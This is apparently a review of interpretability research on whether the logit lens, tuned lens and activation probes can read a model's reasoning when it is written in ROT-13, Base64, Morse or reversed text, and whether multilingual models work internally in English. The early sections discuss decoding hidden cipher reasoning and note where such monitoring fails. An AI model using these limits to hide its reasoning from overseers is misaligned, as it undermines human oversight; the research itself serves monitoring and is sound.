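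Other readings show words that the model never writes. Where the reasoning mentions William Howard Taft, the layer 60 readings include "Wood", "iam", "McKin", "ard" and "Ta". "McKin" is the start of McKinley, another president called William, and "Wood" is probably the start of Woodrow. Neither man appears in the reasoning, so a translation of the cipher would not contain them, but they make sense as guesses about which president comes next. So the lens shows the model's predictions in English, which match a translation only when the model goes on to write what it predicted.

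### From readings to a paragraph

Fang and Marks also built an automatic decoding pipeline. They take the lens's top token at every position, drop repeated words, and give the resulting list to Llama-8B with instructions to reconstruct a corrupted transcript. They don't give Llama-8B the cipher's key or tell it that there is a cipher. Llama-70B then grades how similar the reconstruction is to the true reasoning, from 0 to 10.

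Paraphrases based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40. Averaging the logits over nine layers near the peak (the main text gives 54–62, the appendix 56–64) barely helped. A confidence threshold, which kept only the layer 58 tokens whose scores passed a cut-off, helped significantly. In the 1905 example, the threshold removed most of the stray symbols and half-words but kept "Albany".

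They compared these results with two baselines. The first was the grade for transcripts from two randomly chosen questions. This is useful because all the questions have the same form, so any two transcripts share phrases about states, capitals and going step by step. The second was the grade for the raw cipher, which checks whether the grader can read ROT-13 itself.

The paraphrases contain information that the readings don't. One question was about the US secretary of state in 2009, and the model correctly reasoned that this was Hillary Clinton, serving under Barack Obama. The thresholded readings include both names, but also "Cond" four times, which the paraphrasing model turned into Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush. In the Sally Ride example, it added that she was born in 1951. The year is correct but appears in neither the reasoning nor the readings, so the paraphrasing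 model must have supplied it from its own knowledge.

A threshold doesn't remove every token that is missing from the true reasoning, and "Cond" is one that remains. Condoleezza Rice was secretary of state until January 2009, so "Cond" may have been a candidate before the model wrote "Clinton". If so, the reading reflects part of the model's computation, even though it makes the reconstructed text less accurate.

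The pipeline had other advantages. ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so the model wrote "1905" unencoded. The printed readings also continue past the encoded reasoning, with words that look like the model's final answer, which it gave in ordinary English. If so, the paraphrasing model received a short summary that needed no deciphering. The researchers also chose layer 58 as the best by comparing readings with the true English, which someone facing an unknown code couldn't do. They might still find a good layer by looking for legible readings, since the layer 60 transcript is obviously about presidents and state capitals.

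These problems make the paraphrases poor evidence of exactly what the hidden states contain. The raw readings are better evidence, and they are enough to show that the lens can recover the main steps of the reasoning.

### What the probes found

In the same study, Fang and Marks used activation probes to look for particular people and states. To make a probe for "Sally Ride", they gave the model her name in plain English after an empty reasoning section, recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name, and subtracted the hidden states for random words. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the hidden states in the encoded reasoning.

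The similarity rose near mentions of the person or state in the cipher text. The difference from a random control was largest around layer 20 and declined slowly in later layers. So the model represents a name in cipher somewhat like the same name in English, and this similarity peaks 38 layers before the lens's accuracy does.

The lens and the probe measure slightly different things, so the 38-layer gap between them doesn't show that the lens detects the content late. The lens was scored on the word the model was in the middle of writing, while the probe was scored on how near a state was to a mention of the name. The probe probably responds partly to cipher the model had already written and was reading back. The model could well recognise "Fnyyl Evqr" as Sally Ride in earlier layers than those where it chooses the next word.

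The probe also has an easier task because it measures similarity to one name the researcher already has in mind, while the lens has to rank the right word above the rest of the vocabulary. A probe can therefore find a suspected topic in layers where the lens shows nothing useful, but it can't reveal a topic nobody thought to look for.

### Would it work on other models and codes?

ROT-13 is an easy code to read with the lens because it replaces each English letter with the same cipher letter every time. The training probably made the lens easier to use too. The researchers adapted the model lightly, left its embedding and unembedding unchanged, and trained it on the original model's English reasoning converted to ROT-13. The simplest way for the model to learn this may have been to keep reasoning in English and convert each word in the last layers.

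Fang and Marks acknowledge that their method may have preserved much of the original model's internal layout. They expect that a naturally arising code would probably come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results without prescribing how it reasons. Such a code could be more complex and harder to map onto English, and the model's internal states might also be less aligned with English.

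METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 used apparently ordinary words such as "marinade" in its reasoning, and it is unclear why. If a model used "marinade" as a code word, a lens might show "marinade" at every layer from the middle onwards. This reading would be legible and match the output, but we still wouldn't know what the word stood for.

It would help to test a model that can reason in ROT-13 without special training. The researchers tried prompting open models to do this, including Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, but none succeeded. Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but its weights aren't public, so they couldn't apply a lens to it. These models are old now, and a current open model might succeed.

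A model that can translate a code can't necessarily reason well in it. Guo, in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, taught models to use encoded reasoning on maths problems. The reasoning improved their answers only when the cipher was very simple. With moderately difficult ciphers, the models did no better than when answering directly, even though they could translate the ciphers into English. English lens readings during encoded reasoning may therefore show that a model represents the words it is encoding, but not that the reasoning helps it reach the answer. Guo treats the results as some evidence against models easily learning to reason in codes that are very rare in their training data, but notes that other codes may suit language models better.

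The main analysis by Fang and Marks doesn't include a tuned lens. A tuned lens trained on the new model's cipher output would probably show cipher fragments at layer 58. Translators trained on the original model might work better, because they would have learned to convert a layer 58 state into the English word that usually followed, and fine-tuning often leaves the layout of hidden states mostly intact. This experiment would be easy to run, but nobody seems to have tried it.

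*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant of the Jacobian lens, the J++-lens, that might suit mixed text. The J++-lens groups each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster, and combines the results with different weights. A design like this could in principle give hidden states from enciphered text their own matrix, but only if the text used to fit the lens contained enough cipher to form a cluster, and ordinary text doesn't.

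The main analysis doesn't include a causal test either, so although the English words are decodable at layer 58, we don't know whether the model uses the directions they are decoded from to produce the cipher.

### When the code is in the prompt

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoX*, come closest to testing the logit lens on encoded text that a model reads. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and encoded some of the words with Morse code or emoji. The prompt included the codebook. The models they examined with the lens often did badly:

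| Model | No words encoded | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 72.2% | 30.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.1% | 59.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.3% | 38.2% | 30.1% |

Shi and colleagues applied the lens only at the last token and separately added up the probabilities of tokens from the answer options and tokens from the correctly decoded words. The decoded words peaked in an earlier layer than the answers did. The answers peaked again near the end of the network, close to a peak for the decoded words. The researchers conclude that the models first translate the question, then answer it, and finally combine the two results.

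This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. The token sets include the beginnings of words as well as whole words, so "wa" counts as evidence for "water", although it could equally be the start of "want" or "wall". The encoded words were chosen at random from each question, so they presumably included common ones such as "the" and "is", which a lens will often give some probability whatever the input. The main results don't test the same token sets on questions without those words, which would be a useful comparison.

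Reading only the last token causes another problem, because the state there predicts the start of the model's response. If the model is about to restate the question in plain English, decoded words will appear in the late-layer readings as predictions. The readings also don't show whether the model recognised each encoded word where it appeared, which may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

With five words encoded, the 3B model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a pattern of peaks in that model can't show that it successfully translated the question and then answered it. A correct answer doesn't prove decoding either. In case studies with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered two encoded questions correctly without writing out a translation. When asked separately to decode one of them, which was about Max Weber's account of rational law, it gave "Which word best summarizes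 the law?" It may have answered the encoded version mainly from the options and the words that weren't encoded.

Shi and colleagues also interpret odd tokens among the top 30 readings as signs of what each layer does, suggesting, for example, that "DataExchange" in layers 17–20 may be related to decoding. But "DataExchange" also appears in the layer 60 readings that Fang and Marks printed, taken while the model was writing that Roosevelt was born in New York City. Software terms like this are more likely to be noise that the logit lens produces on many kinds of input.

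*ALICE* (2025) offers a cleaner measurement, though on a very different kind of model. The model, also called ALICE, is built to solve cryptograms in which each letter stands for another according to an unknown key. The paper decodes the hidden states after each layer as if that layer were the last, which is essentially the logit lens, and counts the wrong letters. The readings are easy to interpret because the model's output is the deciphered text, so a reading that agrees with the output is also evidence of deciphering. A general language model reading a cryptogram doesn't output the deciphered letter at each position, so the method doesn't transfer directly.

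### Base64, hexadecimal and Morse

In the absence of lens studies on Base64 and hexadecimal, we can work out some of what to expect from how the codes represent "the cat sat":

| Code | Encoded text |
|---|---|
| ROT-13 | `gur png fng` |
| Hexadecimal | `74 68 65 20 63 61 74 20 73 61 74` |
| Morse | `- .... . / -.-. .- - / ... .- -` |
| Base64 | `dGhlIGNhdCBzYXQ=` |

In hexadecimal, every letter has a fixed two-character code, so "cat" is 63 61 74. But if the text has no spaces, a tokenizer that groups digits in threes splits "636174" into "636" and "174", which cuts the code for "a" in half. Morse also has a fixed code for each letter, but the codes vary in length and consist of punctuation marks, which a tokenizer may join unpredictably.

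Base64 is harder because it encodes letters in groups. *Base64Bench* explains that the encoding joins the letters' 8-bit codes into one string and cuts the string into 6-bit pieces. Three letters therefore become four characters, and a word's encoding depends on where the word starts in the text. On its own, "cat" becomes "Y2F0". In "the cat sat", its letters fall within "IGNhdC", which also contains parts of the spaces on either side. The final "C" holds the last two bits of "t" and the first four bits of the space after it.

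A model reading this text can't identify the whole word until it reaches the token containing that "C", which may also contain part of the next word. Even at that token, the standard lenses should probably show the next piece of Base64. Reading through the input embedding, as in the experiments on split words, would be more likely to show "cat" there, if the model rebuilds words from Base64 in the same way.

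*Base64Bench* describes models' performance at encoding and decoding Base64 as impressive, despite the overlap between characters. An illegible lens reading therefore wouldn't show that the model had failed to decode the text.

When a model writes Base64, English words might appear in the middle layers, as they did with ROT-13. But Base64 encodes letters in groups of three, and these groups often cross word boundaries, so the readings might show parts of two neighbouring words. Dropping repeats would then be less likely to leave a readable sentence.

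### Reversed text

Reversing the order of words keeps the usual tokens but changes what comes next. "The dog chased the cat" becomes "cat the chased dog the", so each word is followed by the one that preceded it in the original sentence.

If a lens shows "dog" at "chased", it has the correct next word, but that doesn't show that the model has noticed the reversal. Someone who read the words in their new order might also expect "dog" after "cat … chased". Seeing "cat" at the same position wouldn't prove much either, because the model has just read that word.

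A better test adds a question whose answer depends on who chased whom. For example, the prompt could explain that the word order is reversed, give the sentence, and continue with "The animal that ran away goes". In the original sentence the cat ran away, so the answer is "meow". If the model ignores the reversal, the dog ran away, and the answer is "woof". The most useful reading is the one at "goes", just before the answer:

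| Reading at "goes" | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "cat" in the middle layers, then "meow" | The model worked out the original order |
| "dog" in the middle layers, then "woof" | The model read the sentence in its new order |
| "meow" with no animal before it | The model got the answer, but the lens didn't show the intermediate step |

Reading "cat" in the middle layers is evidence of understanding here because "cat" is neither the next token nor the answer that would follow from a misreading. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the model could get the same result by always choosing the first animal in the prompt. Asking what sound the chasing animal makes would expose this shortcut, because the intermediate word should then be "dog". Swapping the two animals in the sentence should also swap the readings.

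The tuned lens would probably do worse than the logit lens on this test, since it may show "meow" at the layers where the logit lens shows "cat".

Reversing the letters turns the sentence into "tac eht desahc god eht", which adds a tokenization problem. The tokenizer will probably split "desahc" into pieces unrelated to "chased", and the whole word isn't available to the model until the last piece. The first letter of the original word also comes last, so the model has to recognise a familiar word starting from its end.

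The reversed word "god" is an exception because it is also an ordinary word that usually has its own token. If the lens shows religious words there, the model is probably processing it as the ordinary word. Seeing "dog" in a reading through the input embedding would be unusually good evidence that the model has reversed the letters, because "dog" is neither the current token nor the next one. The standard logit lens should show the start of "eht" at "god", so the absence of "dog" there would mean little.

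## Do English readings of other languages mean that the model works in English?

When a model translates a French word into Chinese, the logit lens often shows the English word in the middle layers. In models trained mostly on English, this signal is probably real, since their middle-layer states seem to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The English readings are much weaker evidence that the model first translates everything into English, and other probes find less English in the same hidden states.

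### The English phase in Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found the pattern in Llama-2, a 2023 model family whose training text was about 90% English. They used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and stops where the Chinese for "flower" should begin. The repetition task uses the same layout but has the same Chinese word on both sides. In the cloze task, the model names something from a description, such as the object used to play soccer and basketball. In all three tasks, the word of interest comes next, so a lens that predicts the next token is suitable.

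For Chinese, they chose words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. Other languages have fewer such words, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the right word:

$$P(\text{language} \mid h_\ell) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{Start}(w)} P(t \mid h_\ell)$$

Here $w$ is the correct word in that language, and $\text{Start}(w)$ is the set of tokens that can begin its spelling. For "flower", this includes "f", "fl" and "flow". If a reading gives "flower" a probability of 0.60, "flow" 0.05 and "f" 0.02, English scores 0.67. The scoring is lenient, because "f" could also begin "forest". To keep the languages apart, Wendler and colleagues dropped words that share a first token with their English translation, such as the French "photographier".

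In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readings up to layer 40 were close to random. From layer 41 to layer 70 they were confident, and the English word was the most likely. The Chinese word became more likely than the English one only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar in all three model sizes, in all three tasks, and with German, French and Russian in place of Chinese, except that when the task was to repeat Chinese words, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, behaved like Llama-2.

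### Concepts that lean towards English

Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that Llama-2 translates its input into English. They point out that the logit lens can't show any part of a hidden state that has no effect on the token scores, and they measured how large the visible part is:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

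$u_t$ is token $t$'s vector in the unembedding. The token energy, $E(h)$, is high when the state $h$ points in directions that many token vectors share. It stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the readings changed from English to Chinese. Most of a middle-layer state therefore has little to do with choosing the next token at that layer.

They suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, and that a concept's vector lies closer to the English word for it than to the word in another language. The model would then be using concepts that lean toward English as a pivot between languages, rather than English words.

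A toy example shows how a mostly language-neutral state can still produce an English reading. Let the state hold four numbers, for the meaning "cat", the meaning "dog", English and French. Each word's score is the number for its meaning plus the number for its language. The state (3, 0, 1, 0) then gives:

| Word | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 + 1 | 0.70 |
| chat (French for "cat") | 3 + 0 | 0.26 |
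| dog | 0 + 1 | 0.03 |
| chien (French for "dog") | 0 + 0 | 0.01 |

The meaning is three times as strong as the lean towards English, but the top token is still English. Someone who looked only at top tokens would overestimate how strongly the state leans towards English.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's output, which was not in English. They expected this training to "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

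### Free text and steering

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a stronger conclusion in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens readings. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the readings included "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French nouns. Small grammatical words like "du" didn't appear in English first. Overall, nouns and verbs often did, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama and Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages.

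This difference makes it unlikely that the models compose whole sentences in English and then translate them, because the readings should then also show English articles and conjunctions. The models seem to choose the main content words in a form close to English and handle the grammar in the language they are writing.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether English directions affect what a model writes. They subtracted the hidden states for one topic from those for another, such as "hate" from "love", and added the difference to the model's states while it was writing:

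$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma v_\ell$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the difference, called a steering vector, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Steering succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and was still coherent. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than any others, including those made from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from all languages would work equally well.

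The result shows that directions taken from English text can change text in other languages. The argument against a shared space is weaker than it sounds, because these models were trained on far more English than Dutch or Mandarin and split English words into fewer tokens. A vector made from English sentences may therefore be a cleaner estimate of the same shared concept. The vectors for one concept in different languages were fairly similar, particularly in the early middle layers, though part of each vector differed by language. The experiment also used vectors averaged from sentences, so it did not test the particular directions that the lens decodes as English words.

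### Models trained on less English

If English readings come from English training data, models with a different mix of languages should give different readings. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models of 13 billion parameters on Japanese:

| Model | Training text | Middle-layer readings for Japanese output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
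| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training, 90% of it Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese, with almost no English when repeating or defining words |

With other languages, LLM-jp's readings leaned towards Japanese when the model was writing Chinese and towards English when it was writing French.

One example suggests that Llama-2's middle layers may lean towards American facts as well as English words, though a single question can't establish this. When asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, Llama-2 eventually gave the right answer, April, but its middle layers favoured September, when American schools start. LLM-jp's readings never showed September.

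*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to 54 translation tasks. In English-to-Chinese translation, the readings from Llama 3.1-8B were mostly English until the last layers, while those from Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model with further training on Chinese, were Chinese in most layers. Readings from Aya-23-8B included several languages at once in layers 20–27, including Japanese, which had no role in the task. English was still significantly ahead of the other languages in Aya. But English was also the source language in this example, so some of the English readings may reflect the word being translated.

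Model size also appears to matter, although the evidence conflicts. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) found that the smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models favoured English answers in their middle layers, while the larger ones favoured answers in the language of the question. In Gemma 2 27B, answers in the question's language were ahead from layer 22, about halfway through the network. Yet the base version of that model showed the most English of the four models that Schut and colleagues tested.

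The difference in scoring could explain this. Schut and colleagues counted every word whose English equivalent appeared in the readings, whereas Lim and colleagues compared the average probabilities of complete answers. Their multiple-choice prompts also listed the answers in the question's language but not in English, so a model could raise the probability of the answer in the question's language by copying it from the prompt. Studies that all use the logit lens can therefore reach different conclusions about how much Gemma works in English.

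The absence of English can be just as misleading. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong English bias in the early and middle layers of Qwen-3-32B and none in BLOOM-7.1B. But BLOOM answered only 16% of the test questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its readings are weak evidence of how a model solves a problem in another language. Logit lens readings of smaller BLOOM models also tend to repeat the current token, which is Hindi when the model is writing Hindi. Conversely, some of Qwen's English readings may have correctly predicted English output, since only 45% of its answers were in the language of the question.

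### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three probes to up to 12 models and 27 languages to test whether the probes agreed on which language a hidden state was "in".

They began with copy, cloze and translation tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues, and used the same first-token scoring. As in the original study, Llama-2-7B often gave English words a high probability even when English was neither the source nor the target language. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, both of which have stronger multilingual abilities than Llama-2. In Apertus-8B, the probability of target-language words also rose earlier.

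Open-ended text has no list of right words to score, so Bayazit and colleagues decoded a short continuation from each layer and used a program to identify its language. They did this with both the raw logit lens and a tuned lens, whose translators they had trained on equal amounts of web text from each of 27 languages.

The third probe doesn't use the vocabulary at all. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 prompts per language and fitted a bell-shaped distribution, or cluster, to each language's states. The probe then scores how well a new state $h$ fits language $k$'s cluster compared with the others:

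$$q_k(h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cluster, $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $h$. A high score for Turkish means that the state resembles the states that Turkish text usually produces.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the three probes gave different results:

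| Probe | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Language of the text decoded from the layer | The most English |
| Tuned lens | The same, after the translator | More of the question's language |
| Cluster probe | Which language's usual states are most similar | More of the question's language, less English, and mixing between languages in earlier layers |

The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Between halfway and three quarters of the way through that model, the logit lens still showed a lot of English while the cluster probe already favoured the question's language. The cluster probe's readings varied considerably between models. Its confidence in any one language dropped sharply near the start of Llama-2 and Aya and later recovered, stayed low until late in Apertus, and was high almost throughout OLMo-2. Neither the subject of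 the questions nor instruction tuning (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant) made much difference.

Bayazit and colleagues also compared ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, taken between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. The cluster probe and the decoding probe rarely chose the same top language at any stage. Agreement was especially low in Apertus, even though its late-layer scores for the top language reached about 0.9, so the probes were apparently often confident about different languages.

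A cluster probe score of 0.9 for French doesn't mean that a state is 90% French, because the probe multiplies small pieces of evidence from many coordinates. If 100 coordinates each favour French over English by a factor of 1.1, the probe favours French by about 13,800 to 1.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's "latent language" directly and they ran no causal tests. They describe their findings as covering models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, although their list of models also includes two versions of GPT-2 and the larger Mistral-Nemo. They tested only one kind of cluster probe.

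The probes can disagree without any of them being wrong. A model that reads a Turkish question has to keep track of the fact that it is in Turkish, however it represents the meaning. The cluster probe is trained on the language of the input text, so it can detect that language even while the logit lens gives an English word as the nearest match for the meaning. The findings are strong evidence against treating any one of these probes as a direct measure of the language a model works in, but they don't show that the English readings are false.

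### How English readings can arise without English processing

A lens can favour some vocabulary items whatever the input, as the results on early layers showed. If the vocabulary is mostly English, a nearly random reading will often look English. The open-ended tests are vulnerable to this because the language identifier has to assign even gibberish to one of the candidate languages, and Bayazit and colleagues report that some continuations from the raw lens were hard to interpret. Wendler and colleagues' test is less vulnerable because a reading counted as English only if it showed the English word for the answer, such as "flower" when the answer was the Chinese for "flower".

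The unembedding could bias the lens toward English even when the reading has the right meaning. A model trained mostly on English has been trained to predict "cat" far more often than "chat", so its output vector for "cat" may match the concept better. In the toy example, suppose the meaning counts 1.3 times as much for English words. The lens then reads the state (3, 0, 0, 0) as "cat" with probability 0.69 and "chat" with probability 0.28. This preference for English comes entirely from the output matrix, because the state has no language component.

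The output matrix may also give English by default, before the model has specified a language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which breaks a model's computation into separate features, found that English needed fewer frequently active features than other languages, as would be expected if English were the default. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also describes English and the Latin script as a default that appears before the target language. If so, an English reading in the middle of the network may mean only that the model hasn't yet added the information that the answer should be in Russian.

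The tokenizer could also contribute. "Flower" has its own token, so the unembedding has a vector for that concept. A Russian word that the tokenizer splits has no such vector, and it shares its first fragment with other words that begin the same way. The lens may therefore show "flower" because it has no Russian entry for the concept. In the repetition task, only 13% of the Russian words were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 55% of the French ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains why the English phase was weaker for Chinese, where every word had its own token. But only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, and Estonian still overtook English in the middle layers when Llama-2-7B copied the words, much as Chinese did.

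Splitting also doesn't explain the differences between the models that Schut and colleagues tested. The table combines their figures for Mandarin, with the token counts coming from the list of topic words and the English share from the generated sentences:

| Model | Tokens per Mandarin word | Words with an English stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.41 | 71% |
| Aya-23-35B | 1.47 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.80 | 55% |
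| Mixtral-8x22B | 3.52 | 69% |

Gemma splits Mandarin words the least and Aya splits them almost as little, yet Gemma's readings show the most English and Aya's the least. Training data explains this gap better than word splitting does, because Aya's developers trained it to support Chinese and Gemma's did not.

Tokenization is harder to rule out as an explanation in the Japanese comparison. Zhong and colleagues scored each word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A Japanese word split into three tokens, each with probability 0.5, scores 0.125, while a single-token English word with probability 0.5 scores 0.5. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and many Japanese characters take several of them. Swallow has about 43,000 tokens and LLM-jp about 97,000. Some of the increase in Japanese readings could therefore come from the larger vocabularies rather than from a change in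 how the models process Japanese.

Some readings cannot be assigned to one language because languages share spellings. "Water" is both English and Dutch, so finding it in a reading of Dutch text is not evidence that the model is using English. Schut and colleagues mark such words separately in their results. Bayazit and colleagues kept words that share a first token across languages, so a reading of "photo" can raise the scores of English and French together. The same problem affects Japanese and Chinese, which *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could not separate by token. Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs with different characters, but their example, the word for "principle", begins with the same character in both languages. Shared characters may have contributed to the Japanese readings when LLM-jp was writing Chinese.

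### The case for a real English signal

None of these mechanisms easily explains the cleanest result, which comes from Llama-2 translating German, French or Russian into Chinese. English isn't part of the task, and the answer has its own Chinese token, which the lens could show and which looks nothing like English. The readings are confident and contain the correct English word for each prompt, so a fixed preference for certain tokens can't have produced them. The state must contain the answer's meaning in a form that the unembedding matches to the English word.

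The Mandarin results also rule out shared spelling as a general explanation. In the study by Schut and colleagues, between 41% and 71% of the Mandarin words had an English stage, even though Mandarin words don't share spellings with English ones.

The signal also shifts with training data as expected. Llama-2 leans towards English, but further training on Japanese adds Japanese readings, and further training on Chinese makes Chinese dominant. Larger vocabularies may explain part of this, but not why Gemma shows so much more English than Aya. Cross-layer transcoders give some independent support, since features for other languages overlapped more with English features as the English share of the training data grew, from 77% to 84%.

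The English readings also seem to carry useful information. Lim and colleagues used the lens to rank answers to multiple-choice questions at each layer, and the rankings were usually more accurate when the answers were translated into English. In the smaller models, pushing the states towards English also improved the final answers. These results and the steering results from Schut and colleagues suggest that the English signal probably has something to do with how the models reach their outputs.

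This evidence fits a shared concept space that leans towards English at least as well as it fits a hidden translation into English. More English training could shift the concepts themselves, improve the output vectors for English words, or both. The logit lens can't separate these effects because it multiplies the model's representation of a concept by the output vectors. Patching experiments can test some of these possibilities more directly.

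### Why a tuned lens without English doesn't refute it

A tuned lens fitted to the model's French output would probably show French at every layer even if the model used an English-like form, so such a reading does not prove that the model never uses one.

In the toy example, suppose the later layers turn (3, 0, 1, 0) into (3, 0, 0, 1), so the model writes "chat" with probability 0.70. A translator trained on such cases can learn to add the constant (0, 0, −1, 1) to every middle-layer state. This removes the state's lean towards English from the reading, so the translator shows "chat" in the middle layer and matches the output perfectly, while the logit lens still reads the same state as "cat".

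Zhong and colleagues changed Swallow's top tokens at layer 26, which were usually English, to Japanese by adding a single vector to the hidden states. The vector was the average difference between the hidden states at layer 26 and at layer 40, the last layer, computed from 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. A tuned lens trained on Japanese text could learn the same shift as its constant term.

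Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lens on 27 languages, and no single constant can be right for all of them. But the translator's matrix can apply a different shift depending on the language information in the state. The cluster probe shows that this information is often available well before the end of the network. So when the question is in French, the tuned lens may use that information to convert the reading into French. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens partly collapses the intermediate evidence into the final language.

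The opposite error is also possible. A tuned lens trained mostly on English text might show English in early layers when the input is French, regardless of what the model was doing.

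## How can a false reading be recognised without changing the model's activations?

Comparing a reading with those from other texts, layers and lenses can expose many false readings. These checks take little compute because they only require running the model and recording its hidden states. They can show that a word would have appeared with other texts too, or that a lens doesn't suit a format, but they can't show that the model uses what the lens displays.

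### Agreement with the final output

Researchers should measure a lens's KL divergence from the final output on the unusual format itself, since a low value on Wikipedia text may not carry over to ROT-13. Suppose a tuned lens at layer 20 has a divergence of 1 bit on ordinary text and 6 bits on ROT-13. Either the translator doesn't suit the cipher's hidden states or the model settles on its output in later layers than usual, but the divergence alone doesn't show which.

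A low divergence also doesn't show that an intermediate reading is right. In the toy riddle that leads from "cat" to "dog", a lens that showed "dog" at the intermediate step could score zero, while the logit lens's correct reading of "cat" is 2.57 bits from the final output. The divergence was the same in the first toy example, where the lens wrongly showed "dog" for a state that meant "cat", so the measure penalises a correct intermediate step as heavily as a mistake.

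At the last layer, the logit lens repeats the model's own output step, so its reading should match the model's output almost perfectly. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports more than 99% agreement there and calls this a tautology, but checking for it can still catch programming errors. Common software returns the last hidden state after normalisation, and a lens that normalises it again gives distorted readings. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report that they made this mistake in an earlier version of their study and had to change one of its conclusions. With the extra normalisation, the lens's top token matched the model's on 16–88% of test questions, depending on the model, compared with 96–100% without it.

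A lens can pass a check for average bias without using the hidden state at all. Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens gives tokens about the same average probability as the final output does, even in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. A lens that always returned the average output would pass this test perfectly. If "the" had an average probability of 5% and no other token had more, that lens would show "the" as the top token at every position.

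### Plain text, other words and nonsense

A researcher who knows what an encoded text means can also give the model the plain version and compare the readings at the end of each word. Shi and colleagues made such a comparison for Morse code, applying the logit lens to questions with none, half or all of the words encoded. If a word such as "cat" doesn't appear in the reading of the plain text, its absence from the reading of the encoded text is only weak evidence that the model failed to decipher it. If it appears in both, the model may have deciphered it or inferred it from the rest of the prompt.

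Changing the encoded word helps to show whether the reading comes from that word. If "the cat sat" is replaced with "the dog sat", which is "gur qbt fng" in ROT13, the reading should change from "cat" to "dog". If it still shows "cat", the reading comes from something other than the encoded word.

A shuffled string such as "nrg fgu gpn" tests for a cruder error. It has the same letters as "gur png fng" but no message, so if the lens shows "cat" equally often on both, those readings don't come from decoding the cipher. But the tokenizer will probably split the new string differently, and a model given gibberish may predict more gibberish. This would make every English word rarer in the readings, so the real message could look more readable than it is.

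Ruscio and Thompson used a stricter version of the comparison between words. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions each. When a model's top choice for the first token of the answer was wrong, they checked whether the right token was readable between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. They counted it as readable only if it reached a higher probability than each of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind. They used the best layer for the right answer and for each decoy, so the choice of layer favoured neither.

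With the logit lens, the right token passed in 23.2–41.8% of these failures. A token would beat eight decoys by chance one time in nine, or 11%, so chance may explain a large part of the lower figure. In a control, the researchers trained a probe with randomly chosen "correct" answers, and the real answers passed 10.0–14.9% of the time, which is close to that 11%.

### Several lenses on the same state

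Ruscio and Thompson repeated the test with a fitted translator, much like a tuned lens, and with a probe trained to distinguish right answers from decoys. The translator found the right token in 33.3–42.5% of failures and the probe in 27.2–30.8%. Although the totals were similar, the logit lens and the translator often succeeded on different questions. Both succeeded on only 36–59% of the questions where at least one did.

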